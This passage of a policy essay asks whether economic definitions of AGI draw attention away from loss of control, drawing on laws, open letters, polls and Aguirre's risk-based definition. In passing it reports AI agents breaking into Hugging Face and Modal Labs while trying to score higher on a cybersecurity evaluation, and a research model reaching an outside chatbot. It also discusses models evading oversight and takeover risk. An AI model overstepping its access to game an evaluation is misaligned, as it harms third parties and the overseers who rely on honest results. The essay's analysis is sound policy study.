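Aguilera Briones also limits how much a definition can steer. It matters where something depends on the word "AGI", such as a contractual right or a legal trigger. Researchers who study deception, oversight or catastrophic capabilities can do their work without deciding whether any system deserves the label. (Aguilera Briones acknowledges a professional interest in the idea of definitional sovereignty, and nobody else has yet tested the framework behind it.)

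RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is a small test of whether an economic definition shapes the advice that follows it. It defines AGI in nearly the Charter's words but drops "highly autonomous". The definition emphasizes measurable performance "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit", as a critic would expect of an economic definition.

RAND advises governments to base workforce policy on market effects, such as displaced labor, but to base safety measures on what AI systems can do. Two of its suggested triggers for rethinking plans are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. It also wants laboratories to track how far AI is automating their research, which is the indicator most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

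A critic could answer that RAND's summary gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as safety examples, but not loss of control. However, language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction, so its choice of examples is weak evidence of what anyone at RAND overlooks.

### The terms that laws use

The main rules on AI rely almost entirely on capability, computing power and harm, which suggests that economic definitions have had little influence on them.

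| Rule | Operative terms | What they rest on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | A general-purpose model shows "significant generality", and poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" | Capability, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Loss of control covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Risk |
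| California's SB 53 (2025) | A "frontier model" took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Computing power and harm |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | Six companies will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Promises by named companies |

None of the first three makes any duty depend on AGI, on the share of paid work that AI can do, or on GDP. Two of them explicitly mention loss of control. SB 53 does use dollar amounts, but to measure the size of a company or a disaster. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full plan for managing such risks.

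Commerce does affect when duties under these laws begin. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI's research model that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 was in training, so it had not reached the stage at which the definition applies. The code of practice narrows this gap because its signatories agree to assess risks over a model's whole life, but signing is voluntary.

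SB 53 handles the problem better by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". However, a laboratory that built an extremely powerful model and sold nothing could have too little revenue for this duty to apply. This revenue threshold, though unrelated to definitions of AGI, is an economic measure that could draw regulators' attention away from loss of control.

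The accord's terms concern how companies organize themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies have until December 31 to appoint their safety teams and auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord's name is unusual. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition.

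METR and many others use that word for AI that outperforms every skilled human, but in federal documents it can now refer to a program that sorts tax forms. If the first premise is right about how much words affect attention, this change could do more than any profit test to make warnings about superintelligence hard to follow. It is too early to know whether this has happened.

### Loss of control in the debates of 2026

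OpenAI's economic definition had been in circulation for eight years by 2026. If it had kept people from discussing loss of control, there should have been little discussion of the subject that summer.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its agents had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" around the new capabilities.

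A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools are for slowing AI down if necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2.

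The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, who told Congress about the newly published Charter in 2018. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI, which wrote the best-known economic definition of AGI, was therefore supporting a request for ways to slow AI down.

Willison summarizes the letter's concern as intense competition combined with AI research that AI itself accelerates. AI speeding up AI research is the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, and Willison describes it without mentioning GDP.

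Dario Amodei's proposals are similar in this respect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A jump in capability would start that wait, before the model has any customers. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He is accusing a company of using danger to shape rules in its own favor, so people who put danger first face the same suspicion about their motives as people who put profit first.

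Christiano's warning is even harder to reconcile with the attention argument. He told the audience at November's Hinton Lectures that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He also proposed measuring takeoff speed by the doubling of world output. Cotra, who defined transformative AI by a tenfold rise in growth, is alarmed as well. Using GDP as a measure did not stop either of them from worrying about control, but both were worried before they chose it. Their example is therefore weak evidence of how an economic definition affects someone who first hears of AGI as a way to make $100 billion.

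Polls give more direct evidence about that person. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" without having thought about the subject that year.

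Nadella discussed safety even in the interview where he proposed 10% growth as the benchmark. By Patel's timestamps, the segment on a world economy growing by 10% lasts a little over six minutes, and the one on "getting AGI safety right" lasts about nine.

This evidence contradicts the strong version of the argument, because the companies, their employees and much of the public were paying attention to loss of control while the economic definitions were still in use. The weak version might be true, because nobody knows how much attention the subject would have received if OpenAI had written a different Charter. But the letter came a week after agents had broken into two companies, which suggests that the definitions made little difference either way. Researchers could test the weak version more directly by giving half of a random sample of people the Charter's definition and the other half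 a definition based on autonomy. They could then describe the same new model to everyone and ask what they would want to know about it.

### The opposite complaint

Other critics think fears about AGI get too much attention. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argues in *The Humanist Review of AI* that the discussion should move away from AGI, and from speculative fears about it, toward policies for "pro-worker" AI, meaning tools that add to what people can do instead of replacing them. ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) summarizes the paper.

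Acemoglu describes a trap that keeps pro-worker tools from appearing. Businesses plan for automation because they expect technology companies to offer nothing else, and technology companies build only automation because they think that is all businesses want. Both expectations then come true, even if both sides would have done better with something else. He suggests that governments create demand for pro-worker tools, pay for demonstrations that they work, and invest in the infrastructure they need, none of which requires deciding whether AGI exists.

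Several other authors make a similar complaint, but their objection is to AGI as a goal and hardly depends on whether it is defined economically. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research*, argue that the pursuit of AGI obscures worthwhile scientific and social goals. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about how AI is affecting society.

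*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible, and warns that overestimating the danger could divert regulators from more immediate and measurable harms. It recommends that policymakers treat this finding as a baseline for monitoring, not as a ceiling on the risk, and argues that better measurement would help prevent both overreaction and inaction.

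The same paper compares the mandates of government institutes. South Korea's AI Safety Institute covers loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses mainly on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. People in both countries have access to the same definitions of AGI, so something other than the definitions must explain most of the difference.

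Acemoglu and Byrnes each say their own subject is the neglected one. Both can be right only if they have different audiences in mind, and they may well, since Byrnes is writing about economists and Acemoglu about the AI industry and public debate. Both also treat attention as fixed, so that one subject gains only what the other loses. That is realistic for the staff of a small government institute but less realistic for the public. Acemoglu cites a figure of nearly 52% of Americans who worry about what AI will do to their jobs, and many of them must also be among the 73% who are concerned about human survival.

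### Job loss as a way to lose control

Some writers don't treat economic effects and loss of control as separate subjects, because they think losing work is one way people could lose control. AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, describes an AI that deliberately kills everyone as a "wild corner case" of a more capable agent getting its way. Capable people usually get their way by earning salaries, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. AI could outcompete people at each of these, leaving them with little influence even if no machine ever attacked them.

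*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) makes a related case to researchers who mostly study misuse and existential risk. It argues that replacing human labor could weaken both people's direct control as voters and consumers and the indirect influence they gain from helping to run society. A strike is an example of indirect influence. It works because the employer needs the strikers, so an employer who needs no workers can ignore it.

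Economic measures partly indicate how much control people have. In Restrepo's example with plentiful computing power, workers earn 1% of all income. If people owned none of the machines, they would direct only about 1% of spending, and companies would have little reason to make what they wanted. Even that spending might not reflect their own wishes. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* compares people dealing with much more capable AIs to a five-year-old dealing with parents, who can usually change what the child wants by pointing something out. Standard economics takes preferences as given, so it would treat the resulting purchases as free choices.

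This applies best to passive loss of control. The labor share would not reveal an agent that breaks out of a test environment.

Economic terms may also reach people who are unmoved by arguments about risk, because nearly everybody has a job or depends on someone who does. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants governments to stop the development of AGI, uses them this way. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he tells readers who work mostly by computer or phone that AGI could do their jobs at least as well as they can. He then asks them to picture the ten most competent people they know combined into one tireless worker who costs less than the minimum wage. He wants readers to take AGI seriously before he argues that nobody could control it.

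Worry about jobs may not turn into worry about control. Someone who fears being laid off may ask for retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would make a model easier to shut down. The two concerns sometimes lead to similar proposals. Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" that helps people instead of replacing them, which is close to what Acemoglu means by pro-worker AI, although Acemoglu calls the fears that motivate Aguirre speculative.

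### Definitions built around risk

Aguirre calls the $100 billion test "rather more mercenary than highbrow". He describes it as a test of revenue, whereas the press reports were about profit. His own definition, in Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

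Systems with only one or two of these properties are familiar. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly competent but narrow. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but may need somebody to check and direct it. Aguirre thinks the combination of all three makes people so effective and would let machines replace them entirely. He also thinks AI that combines them at a superhuman level would be inherently uncontrollable.

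The definition is meant to support rules that would make developers of systems combining the three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from strict liability. Aguirre also wants legal limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, with chips designed to enforce them. Unlike the Charter's definition, this one quickly leads readers to ask the right question, which is what a system does when no one is directing it, because they have to rate the system's autonomy.

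But the definition depends on a contested judgment about what makes AI dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think an AI's power depends on what people connect it to, would see no reason to single out this combination wherever it occurs. A system that had all three properties but worked under close supervision would carry strict liability before it had hurt anyone. A narrow system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would lack generality, although it might do far more damage. People who disagree about the danger would therefore also disagree about the definition, so it could not help them settle their disagreement.

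The judgment is even more visible in the definition of Tool AI, which Aguirre describes as including "guaranteed control". This makes Tool AI safe by definition. If a product sold as Tool AI escaped its developer's control, it would never have been Tool AI, and a regulator would still have to find out beforehand which products met the definition.

Full AGI is also a very demanding standard. Aguirre points out that no human meets it, since it requires matching top experts at essentially every cognitive task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably fell well short of it, so a warning triggered by full AGI could come too late, as could one based on GDP. Aguirre partly avoids this problem by proposing tiers of regulation that begin with less capable systems, but then regulation depends mostly on the tiers and little on the definition of AGI.

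Aguirre could fairly answer that false alarms matter less in a definition meant as a warning, but companies could still adjust their products to avoid the label. Autonomy would be the easiest of the three properties to reduce on paper. A company facing strict liability could make its agents ask for permission every few minutes, and its staff could approve each request without reading it.
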